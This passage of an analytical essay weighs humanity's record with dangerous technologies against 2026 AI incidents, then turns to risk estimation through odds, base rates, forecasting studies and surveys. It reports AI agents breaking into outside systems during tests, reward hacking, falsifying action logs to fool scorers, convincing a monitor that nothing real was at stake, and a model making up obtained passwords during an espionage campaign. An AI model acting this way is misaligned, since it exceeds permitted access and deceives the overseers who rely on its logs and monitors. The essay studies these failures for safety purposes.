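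Anthropic began its search on 23 July, found the three incidents the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. But the earliest incident dated from April. In August the company found a fourth, an intrusion from January that its first search had missed. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months, although the evidence was in Anthropic's own files. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

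Anthropic also had to correct its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures than to failures in how the models behaved, because the models seemed to believe that everything they encountered was simulated. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in a later assessment, which said that the models had tended to explain away strong evidence that they were on the real internet and had recklessly pursued their task. A company that corrects itself in public is easier to trust, but the first explanation reflected better on Anthropic's product than the corrected one.

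Other organisations have had similar accidents, so one careless company can't explain them all. Meta has said that its models also broke into real systems during testing. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Most of these failures happened in tests meant to make AI safer. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did, so ordinary users faced much less danger. But the foot-and-mouth virus also escaped while scientists were studying it in order to control it.

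### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

The clearest case of misuse came earlier. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and people made a few important decisions. The attackers succeeded in a few cases. Claude also made things up, such as by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

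Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, banned the accounts and notified the victims as it investigated, and told the public in November. Some security researchers complained that it published too little technical evidence for others to check its account. Even so, it disclosed the campaign about two months after noticing it, while the Soviet Union concealed its biological weapons programme for two decades.

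Anthropic could catch the attackers because they were using Claude on Anthropic's computers. Nobody can monitor use this way when people download a model and run it themselves, and OpenAI expects such models to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Developers are therefore better placed to detect misuse than biological weapons inspectors ever were, but only while the most dangerous models stay on developers' computers.

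### A known problem that kept growing

Neglect of slow harm is harder to find in AI's short record. The nearest parallel is "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Researchers have known about it for at least a decade. It matters because developers train models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results on tasks, and a flawed task can reward cheating.

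Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring 2026 the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Reviewers dismissed some correct warnings. In April the company froze changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the task sets in use.

Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating to see what such flaws can do. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on making biological weapons in order to score well with an automated grader. None of the released models that Anthropic put through the same cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded some of the conduct that led to the July breach.

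Anthropic at least stopped to deal with the problem while it was getting worse, which governments have not done with carbon dioxide. But it stopped only once flaws were appearing faster than its staff could handle them, and it suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to its own incidents.

### What the companies stopped

Both companies gave up time and money in response. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. Earlier in the year, before any of the incidents came to light, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy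 work and paused most new product features.

OpenAI stopped again in September, this time halting training of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it cut the training environments off from the internet and had teams of agents try to break out of them. The agents found several ways out, which OpenAI says it has closed.

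In the same month, OpenAI dropped the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that the model had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests. In November, Anthropic postponed the first and most expensive stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January.

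These decisions are evidence of care. Two companies in fierce competition stopped valuable work when no law required it, which counts against the view that a race makes restraint impossible. But the pauses were brief and partial. Anthropic's smaller research projects continue during the delay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have solved the problem quickly or accepted more risk, and we can't tell which from the length of the delay. Employees of both companies say that some unreleased models have become harder to control, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), but neither company has announced a general halt.

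Some of the changes will outlast the pauses. In June, OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the run continue. Under the new rules, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A central system called Control Room can now stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it blocks the models if it breaks down, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. AI developers can tolerate stopping for a false alarm, but a nuclear system that shut down whenever in doubt would leave a country unable to retaliate.

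### Investigations on the company's terms

OpenAI also published a long report on the July breach and let outsiders investigate, whereas no Soviet officer could have invited foreign researchers to study what happened on B-59. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, unpaid, and received over a thousand complete transcripts.

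But the outsiders' investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, so it left out the earlier warnings and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked for this narrow period. OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues found the agents' conduct extraordinary, but people's decision to keep the test running in June was better evidence about human reliability, and OpenAI was left to judge that decision itself.

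A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have access like that of the American air crash investigation agency, by law if necessary. METR says a thorough investigation would require running the models, interviewing staff and examining the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic's later agreement with METR provides some of this access. It initially runs for eight weeks, extends beyond the dates of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

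A second review shows why outside checks matter. In October, METR and Redwood reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### Promises, talks and laws

Coordination is the weakest part of the record. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The reasoning is the same as in an arms race. Anthropic did pause some work that summer, which was more than it had committed to do. But the delay was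 only six weeks, which is a mild test, and a commitment is most useful when it is hard to keep.

Since then, the companies have asked for help restraining one another. Some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for coordination on the speed of AI development. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. He suggested measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He also published OpenAI's figures, even though they help rivals gauge the company's progress.

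thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this measure covers only the first stage of training and depends on the data each company uses. A company could therefore respect the limit and still make its models more capable. Arms control has dealt with imperfect measures before, since missile counts never captured everything about a nuclear force. The larger problem is that nobody has agreed to the limit yet.

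In September, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump said the companies would "self-police", according to the Associated Press. That month, the United States and China also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks. Washington and Moscow set up their direct link only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The US-China channel has come at a much earlier stage, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

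Binding rules exist, but they are modest. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. In July 2026, the EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. That would hardly affect the decisions of Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November.

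None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training a more powerful model. Amodei says voluntary measures are not enough, and he now wants American law to require a risk assessment before each new training run, mandate independent testing, and let a regulator block dangerous releases. Established companies can gain from rules that burden smaller rivals, which is a reason to examine the details of his proposal but doesn't make it wrong.

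### Nuclear weapons and genetic engineering at a similar age

Whether this record is good or bad depends on what we compare it with. The first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, biologists first joined DNA from different organisms in the laboratory in 1972, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If we count each technology's age from these dates, AI is about four years old. This makes AI's record look slightly better than it should, because researchers had been building capable systems for a decade before ChatGPT.

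| | Nuclear weapons | Genetic engineering | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists see the danger | Before the first bomb | Within two years | Decades before |
| Main holders in the first four years | One government, then two | University laboratories | A few companies |
| First binding national rules | After one year | After four years, for publicly funded work | After two years, in the EU |
| First binding limit shared by rival powers | After 18 years | Weapons already banned | None so far |

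AI's developers have been warned about its dangers. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might one day take control, and in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies kept building AI anyway, as the Manhattan Project's physicists had kept building the bomb.

American law put nuclear materials under government control in 1946, a much stricter measure than any AI law today. But attempts at international control failed that year, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did not agree to stop testing in the atmosphere until 1963. Nuclear weapons killed well over 100,000 people within four years of their invention. AI has done nothing comparable, and its developers have been far more open about accidents than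 nuclear weapons developers were.

The comparison with genetic engineering is less favorable to AI. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments, though nobody had been harmed. Scientists observed the suspension for about seven months, until they agreed on precautions at a conference at Asilomar in California. In 1976, the American government made similar rules a condition of its research funding, and it later relaxed them after the experiments proved safer than many had feared. AI companies, by contrast, have mostly stopped separately and after accidents, and have decided for themselves when to restart.

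The biologists also had less to lose. Their work had little commercial value in 1974, and most depended on public money that the government could withdraw. AI developers answer to investors and compete for customers, while their governments compete with each other. This fits an earlier pattern, in which people were much more careful with chlorofluorocarbons, where safety was cheap, than with carbon dioxide, where it was not. On present evidence, those who control AI are handling it more openly than governments handled nuclear weapons, but with less restraint than biologists showed when they suspended their experiments. Neither comparison suggests that reliability has grown nearly as fast as capability.

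### Do small failures prevent large ones?

OpenAI calls the July breach a "warning shot". A warning can lead people to prevent something worse, but it can also be the first sign of a problem they won't solve. Safety researchers have argued about this since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that every workplace accident with a major injury came with 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. If small and large accidents share causes, the small ones indicate which large ones to expect, and reducing them prevents large ones too. But they don't always share causes, and BP's refinery at Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 workers there in 2005.

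Nuclear history has examples of slow learning. The US air force ended its alert flights with armed nuclear weapons before any accident had caused a nuclear explosion, but only after two crashes. In 1966 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with another aircraft over Spain, and two of the bombs scattered plutonium near the village of Palomares. The air force then cut back the flights, and it ended them after another bomber crashed in Greenland two years later.

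If AI companies are learning from their accidents, accidents with the same cause should become rarer even as the companies run more agents. The companies should also find accidents before the victims do, and outsiders should be able to confirm the fixes. If the small failures are instead early signs of larger ones, the same problems will keep recurring after each fix, and the harm will grow as the models become more capable.

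The events of May to July 2026 fit the gloomier pattern. OpenAI's agents communicated without permission and reached the internet, OpenAI fixed part of the problem, and the agents then did both again with worse results. The September incident looks better. A model again reached the internet, but its access was limited, OpenAI's own monitor detected it, and the company stopped training. OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to find intrusions it might never have looked for, so Anthropic learned from a rival within days.

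Anthropic recreated one of its incidents as a simulation to test its models. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is a large improvement but still a high rate. Anthropic warns that the result may not carry over to the real world, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

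Fewer accidents would not necessarily mean less harm. If learning from accidents halved their number each year while more capable models tripled the harm from each one, the total harm would still grow by half every year. The researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone can prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Learning from accidents also can't work if the first failure of a new kind is a catastrophe. One investigator of the July breach called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

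Learning also requires an accurate record of what happened. Crash investigators can trust that the aircraft has not tampered with its flight recorder. In July, many of OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify the logs of their actions to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all on a small scale. When Anthropic tested one of its new monitors on the Claude Mythos 5 incident, the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing real was at stake. If later models became better at falsifying logs or convincing monitors, the number of known incidents could fall while the models grew more dangerous.

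## How far should this argument move an estimate of the risk from AI?

If AI's capabilities are growing faster than people's reliability, AI will probably raise existential risk, but we can infer much less about the size of the increase.

An increase in risk can be likely but small. Suppose AI has a 75% chance of raising total risk and a 25% chance of lowering it. If the increase would be 10 percentage points and the decrease 1 point, AI raises the risk by about 7 points on average. If the increase would instead be only 0.1 points, AI lowers the risk by about 0.2 points on average, even though an increase is three times as likely as a decrease.

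Humanity's record with powerful technology tells us little about how large the risk from AI is. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 0.1% from nuclear war and 10% from unaligned AI. Nuclear weapons and advanced AI are both dangerous technologies in unreliable hands, so the argument's premises are consistent with either figure.

### Updating by odds

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule says how evidence should change them:

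new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that AI raises total risk, and the evidence is that the argument looks sound after careful study. Suppose the argument would have a 60% chance of looking sound if AI raises the risk and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The ratio is then three, so someone who starts at odds of 1 to 1 (50%) moves to 3 to 1 (75%).

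| Starting probability that AI raises total risk | After a ratio of 1.2 | After a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 25% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% |

Nobody can measure this ratio, but we can ask how often the argument would look sound for a harmless technology. In its general form, the argument applies to steam engines and quantum computers as well as to AI. If it had a 75% chance of looking sound even when AI did not raise the risk, the ratio could be no higher than 1.33, because its chance of looking sound when AI did raise the risk can't exceed 100%. The evidence specific to AI supports a higher ratio, because few harmless technologies could do most intellectual work or would have broken into other companies' computers during testing, as some AI systems have. A ratio of three therefore seems defensible for the argument with this evidence included, but high for the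 general claim that people handle power badly.

A second argument may add much less than it seems to. If the argument that AI will develop too fast for institutions to adapt also deserves a ratio of three on its own, multiplying the two ratios turns even odds into odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. But both arguments rely on the same history of slow and careless institutions, so anyone who finds one convincing will usually find the other convincing too, whether or not AI is dangerous.

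The correct ratio for the second argument depends on how likely it is to look sound when the first already does. Suppose that likelihood is 90% if AI raises the risk and 75% if it doesn't. The ratio is then 1.2, which raises the odds from 3:1 to only 3.6:1, a probability of 78%.

The error from treating overlapping arguments as independent grows with the number of arguments. Starting from even odds, five arguments with a likelihood ratio of three each would give 243 to 1, or 99.6%, if they were independent, but only 75% if they all restated the same evidence. AI Impacts warns that the arguments it lists may be different ways of reasoning about one situation. Evidence about what goals AI systems acquire in training is closer to independent of humanity's record, so it can count almost in full. The Hugging Face breach is evidence about both the agents' behaviour and OpenAI's carelessness, so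 someone who uses it in both arguments has to avoid counting it twice.

### Counting past catastrophes

Even a good likelihood ratio has to be applied to a starting estimate, and one candidate is the historical rate of great disasters. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. For events that killed at least 10%, he gives a rate of 0.2% a year, or about a 5% chance in 25 years.

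The 2% comes from counting the events listed in Steinhardt's draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*. The 0.2% is extrapolated, because no event on the list since 1500 killed as many as 10% of humanity. The worst, the Second World War, killed 3.1%. Steinhardt found that the rate of disasters killing at least a given share of humanity is roughly proportional to one divided by that share, and he used this pattern to estimate the rate for disasters killing at least 10%. The estimate is reasonable, since two earlier events on his list did pass 10%, the Plague of Justinian in the 540s and the Black Death in the 1340s. That is about one per thousand years since the start of the common era.

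Steinhardt doesn't extend the same curve to the death of everyone, and there are strong reasons not to. Doing so would give a risk of 0.02% a year, or about 2% a century, which is twenty times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. At 0.02% a year, humanity would have had practically no chance of surviving for 200,000 years, so the extended curve must be wrong unless something about modern life has made extinction far more likely.

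For smaller disasters, the curve predicts an event killing at least 0.1% of humanity about once every five years, but the list contains fewer than one a decade. Steinhardt suggests that historians may have missed some of these disasters, or that a different kind of curve fits better. Since the curve already fails when extended tenfold toward smaller disasters, it is a poor guide when extended a hundredfold toward larger ones.

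The choice of curve can matter more than the data. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, fits 111 types of curve to deaths in wars from 1816 to 2014 and finds an astronomically low chance that a war would kill everyone. It then repeats the exercise with data from 1400 to 2000. But a fitted curve doesn't account for why disasters stop. Famines ease when there are fewer people to feed, and a disease that kills its hosts too quickly runs out of people to infect. An engineered virus or a hostile AI system might have no such limit, so a curve could also make extinction look too unlikely.

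Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survivorship bias does not distort estimates based on history. Even if he is right, we can't fill in the missing part of the curve from a record without extinctions.

The recent record is also better than one might expect from the argument. Steinhardt's longer list, which includes smaller disasters, has nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each in the second. Mass deaths became rarer just as humanity acquired its most destructive weapons. Better farming and peace between the great powers probably explain much of the improvement. But nuclear weapons could make disasters both rarer and worse, and in that case we would still expect to see a few calm decades.

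Steinhardt starts from the historical rate of disasters, which gives a 5% chance that one will kill a tenth of humanity within 25 years. He accepts that the harmlessness of most earlier technologies should lower his estimate for AI. He still expects AI to add 10 percentage points, because it shares features with past causes of disaster, such as the ability to copy itself. Two thirds of his 15% total therefore comes from his judgement about AI.

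### What eight weeks of argument changed

If the argument were as persuasive as a ratio of three suggests, one might expect discussion to bring informed people closer to agreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this for AI risk in general in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). After the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to produce agreement, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and other people worried about AI, whom the institute found mainly through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community.

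The participants read background material, debated online and joined video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The study counted extinction and a near-total collapse lasting a million years as existential catastrophes, but not a permanent dystopia.

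| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Most of the small change in estimates wasn't a response to the other side. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could describe the other's arguments well. But the institute chose people because they disagreed, so the gap exaggerates how far apart informed people usually are.

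The best crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the sceptic and the concerned participant in a typical pair. The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance but expected it to raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. It would therefore multiply the odds they gave by about ten, while eight weeks of discussion had multiplied them by 1.2. The Hugging Face breach, three years later, is closer to the kind of evidence they wanted, although it does not show that AI can do everything the question required.

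The groups agreed about more than their estimates suggest. Both saw about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

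Rosenberg and colleagues connect this to general views about how the world works. The sceptics tended to assume that it changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many animal species that died out after humans arrived. The study describes these views but doesn't measure how much of the gap between the two groups they explain. It does find that forecasts about events before 2030 explain little of the gap, so these general views could explain much of it.

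The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The early premises of the argument from humanity's record describe things that happened, which should appeal to them, but the step from bombs and viruses to AI is theoretical. Suppose the argument tripled the odds someone gives to an AI catastrophe. A sceptic would go from 0.12% to 0.36%, and a concerned participant from 20% to 43%. The sceptic would still think a catastrophe very unlikely. The concerned participant probably shouldn't move that far, since people who work on AI safety have usually heard the argument before and allowed for it in their estimates.

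### Asking AI researchers

Surveys offer another starting point. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about extinction in several differently worded questions. One was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

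The result is good evidence that the worry isn't confined to a few outsiders, but weaker evidence that the risk is 5%. AI researchers know how the systems work, but that doesn't make them skilled at forecasting or familiar with the history of dangerous technologies. They also answered before the agents and breaches of 2026, and may think differently now.

Answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people attending an event about AI risk at Harvard University gave an average answer of about 50% to an adapted version of the question before the event began. People who choose to attend such an event are likely to be worried already. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a different bias in surveys of researchers, who may have entered the field because they were optimistic about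 what it could achieve.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers gave a date after 2100 for when every occupation could be fully automated, although the two questions describe nearly the same situation. If wording can shift answers about the arrival of AI this much, the difference between a 5% and a 10% estimate of extinction risk may mean very little.

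The definition of a catastrophe can change the results even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, questioned over three rounds in late 2025, thought 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if people carried on as usual. With practical precautions, five still exceeded 10%. But the study's examples of a catastrophe include a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause. An expert could accept all these figures and still think the existential risk is negligible.

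Survey answers also depend partly on the arguments. If researchers answered 5% partly because they found the argument from humanity's record convincing, someone who starts from their answer and then updates on the argument counts it twice. The problem is clearer when the respondents are AI systems. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question that AI Impacts had used. The models learned from human writing, including surveys like the AI Impacts one, so their answers hardly count as new evidence.

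The question also covers only the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, not the chance that it will prevent others. A researcher who answered 5% might still believe that AI would lower total risk, if they thought it would reduce the risk from engineered pandemics and other dangers by more than 5 percentage points.

### Are such probabilities any use?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They think a government can trust a probability if it comes from a suitable reference class, as an insurer's estimate of car crashes does, or from a well-tested theory, as an astronomer's estimate of asteroid impacts does. Estimates of AI risk have neither basis, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and stating that judgement as a number makes it look more exact than it is.

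A forecaster's record also cannot settle whom to believe. Suppose one person puts the risk of some disaster at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. Fifty years without the disaster would be only about 1.6 times as likely on the lower estimate as on the higher one. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research in which experts forecasting over 25 years did better than simple extrapolation on some questions, though much less well than they did over periods of up to two years.

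One reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk. If a government lets companies train ever more capable models, it acts as if the danger were smaller than the benefits, whether or not anyone writes down a number. Writing one down at least lets other people challenge it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this for private decisions, but they object to governments restricting what people may do based on beliefs that reasonable people reject.

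Another reply is that a very rough estimate may be enough. *Big bang, low bar*, an article responding to critics who dismiss the risk as hypothetical, defends the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be for us to ignore it. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the median sceptic's estimate of a 0.12% chance amounts to about ten million expected deaths. One sceptic in the forecasting study wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

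But the sceptics' own final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, or from 8,000 to 160 million expected deaths. So even among people who think the risk is small, the principle can justify almost anything from modest precautions to treating AI as an emergency. It also applies to the dangers of caution. Delaying AI has some small chance of leaving humanity without a defence against an engineered pandemic, and that possibility deserves equal attention.

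The objection is therefore strongest against policies that depend on the exact figure. A ban lasting decades might be justified at a risk of 20% but not at 0.1%. Reporting accidents, letting outsiders check a company's safeguards and giving defenders early access to new models are much lighter burdens, and would be sensible at either figure. The argument from humanity's record can support these measures without an estimate of the risk, because they make people more reliable and so better at handling any powerful technology.

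### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build an estimate from the future instead of the past. They ask how humanity could survive AI and find four main ways:

1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
3. Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
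4. People can reliably detect and disable any AI system that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To find the probability of that, one estimates the chance that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiplies the four estimates.

| Chance that each safeguard works, in order | Chance that AI destroys humanity |
|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6% |
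| 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 22% |
| 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 48% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 66% |

Cappelen and colleagues reject the first row as too optimistic and conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the first two safeguards saves humanity must accept a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI appears. To keep the total risk below 5%, they must be more than 75% confident that AI's goals or human oversight would prevent disaster. When the problem is stated this way, optimists have to explain which safeguards they are relying on.

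These results aren't directly comparable with Ord's or the forecasters' because they cover a few thousand years and count the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives as destruction. The long period makes the fourth safeguard especially hard to maintain. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 14% chance of lasting two thousand years.

The method is also biased towards low estimates, because each safeguard added to the list reduces the estimated risk. A fifth safeguard with an even chance of working would halve every figure in the table, and Cappelen and colleagues accept that there may be other ways to survive. Listing the steps that must all happen before a catastrophe creates the same bias, since each extra step lowers the estimate. The probabilities for the safeguards are personal judgements, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to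 each of the four.

An estimate based on humanity's record starts with events that people can count, but Freitas-Groff's averages varied more than a thousandfold depending on the reference class. Estimates based on the survival stories don't require a reference class, but they rely on judgements that nobody can check against past cases, and they vary even more.

The two methods work better together. Humanity's record is direct evidence about bans and oversight, which depend on governments keeping agreements and on people catching dangerous mistakes. It has little bearing on what goals AI systems will have, and none on whether scientific barriers will stop AI. Suppose someone gives each of the four safeguards a 50% chance of working, and the record persuades them to lower the chances for a ban and for oversight to 30%. Their estimate of the risk rises from about 6% to 12%. If they had started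 at 90% for each safeguard and lowered the same two to 80%, their estimate would quadruple but remain tiny, going from 0.01% to 0.04%.

Cappelen and colleagues suggest that accidents could make a ban more likely by convincing governments that the danger is real. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that would have destroyed a small city if a safety device had not stopped it. Because no disaster happens, nobody intervenes, and a more powerful system destroys humanity ten years later. On this view, the breaches of 2026 may have made a ban more likely, even though they are bad news about oversight. So far they have led to short pauses and voluntary promises, so they have probably raised the chance of a ban only slightly.

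Someone who has already lowered their estimates of the chances of a ban and of successful oversight because of humanity's record with powerful technology has taken the argument into account. If they then tripled their odds of catastrophe, they would be counting the same history twice.
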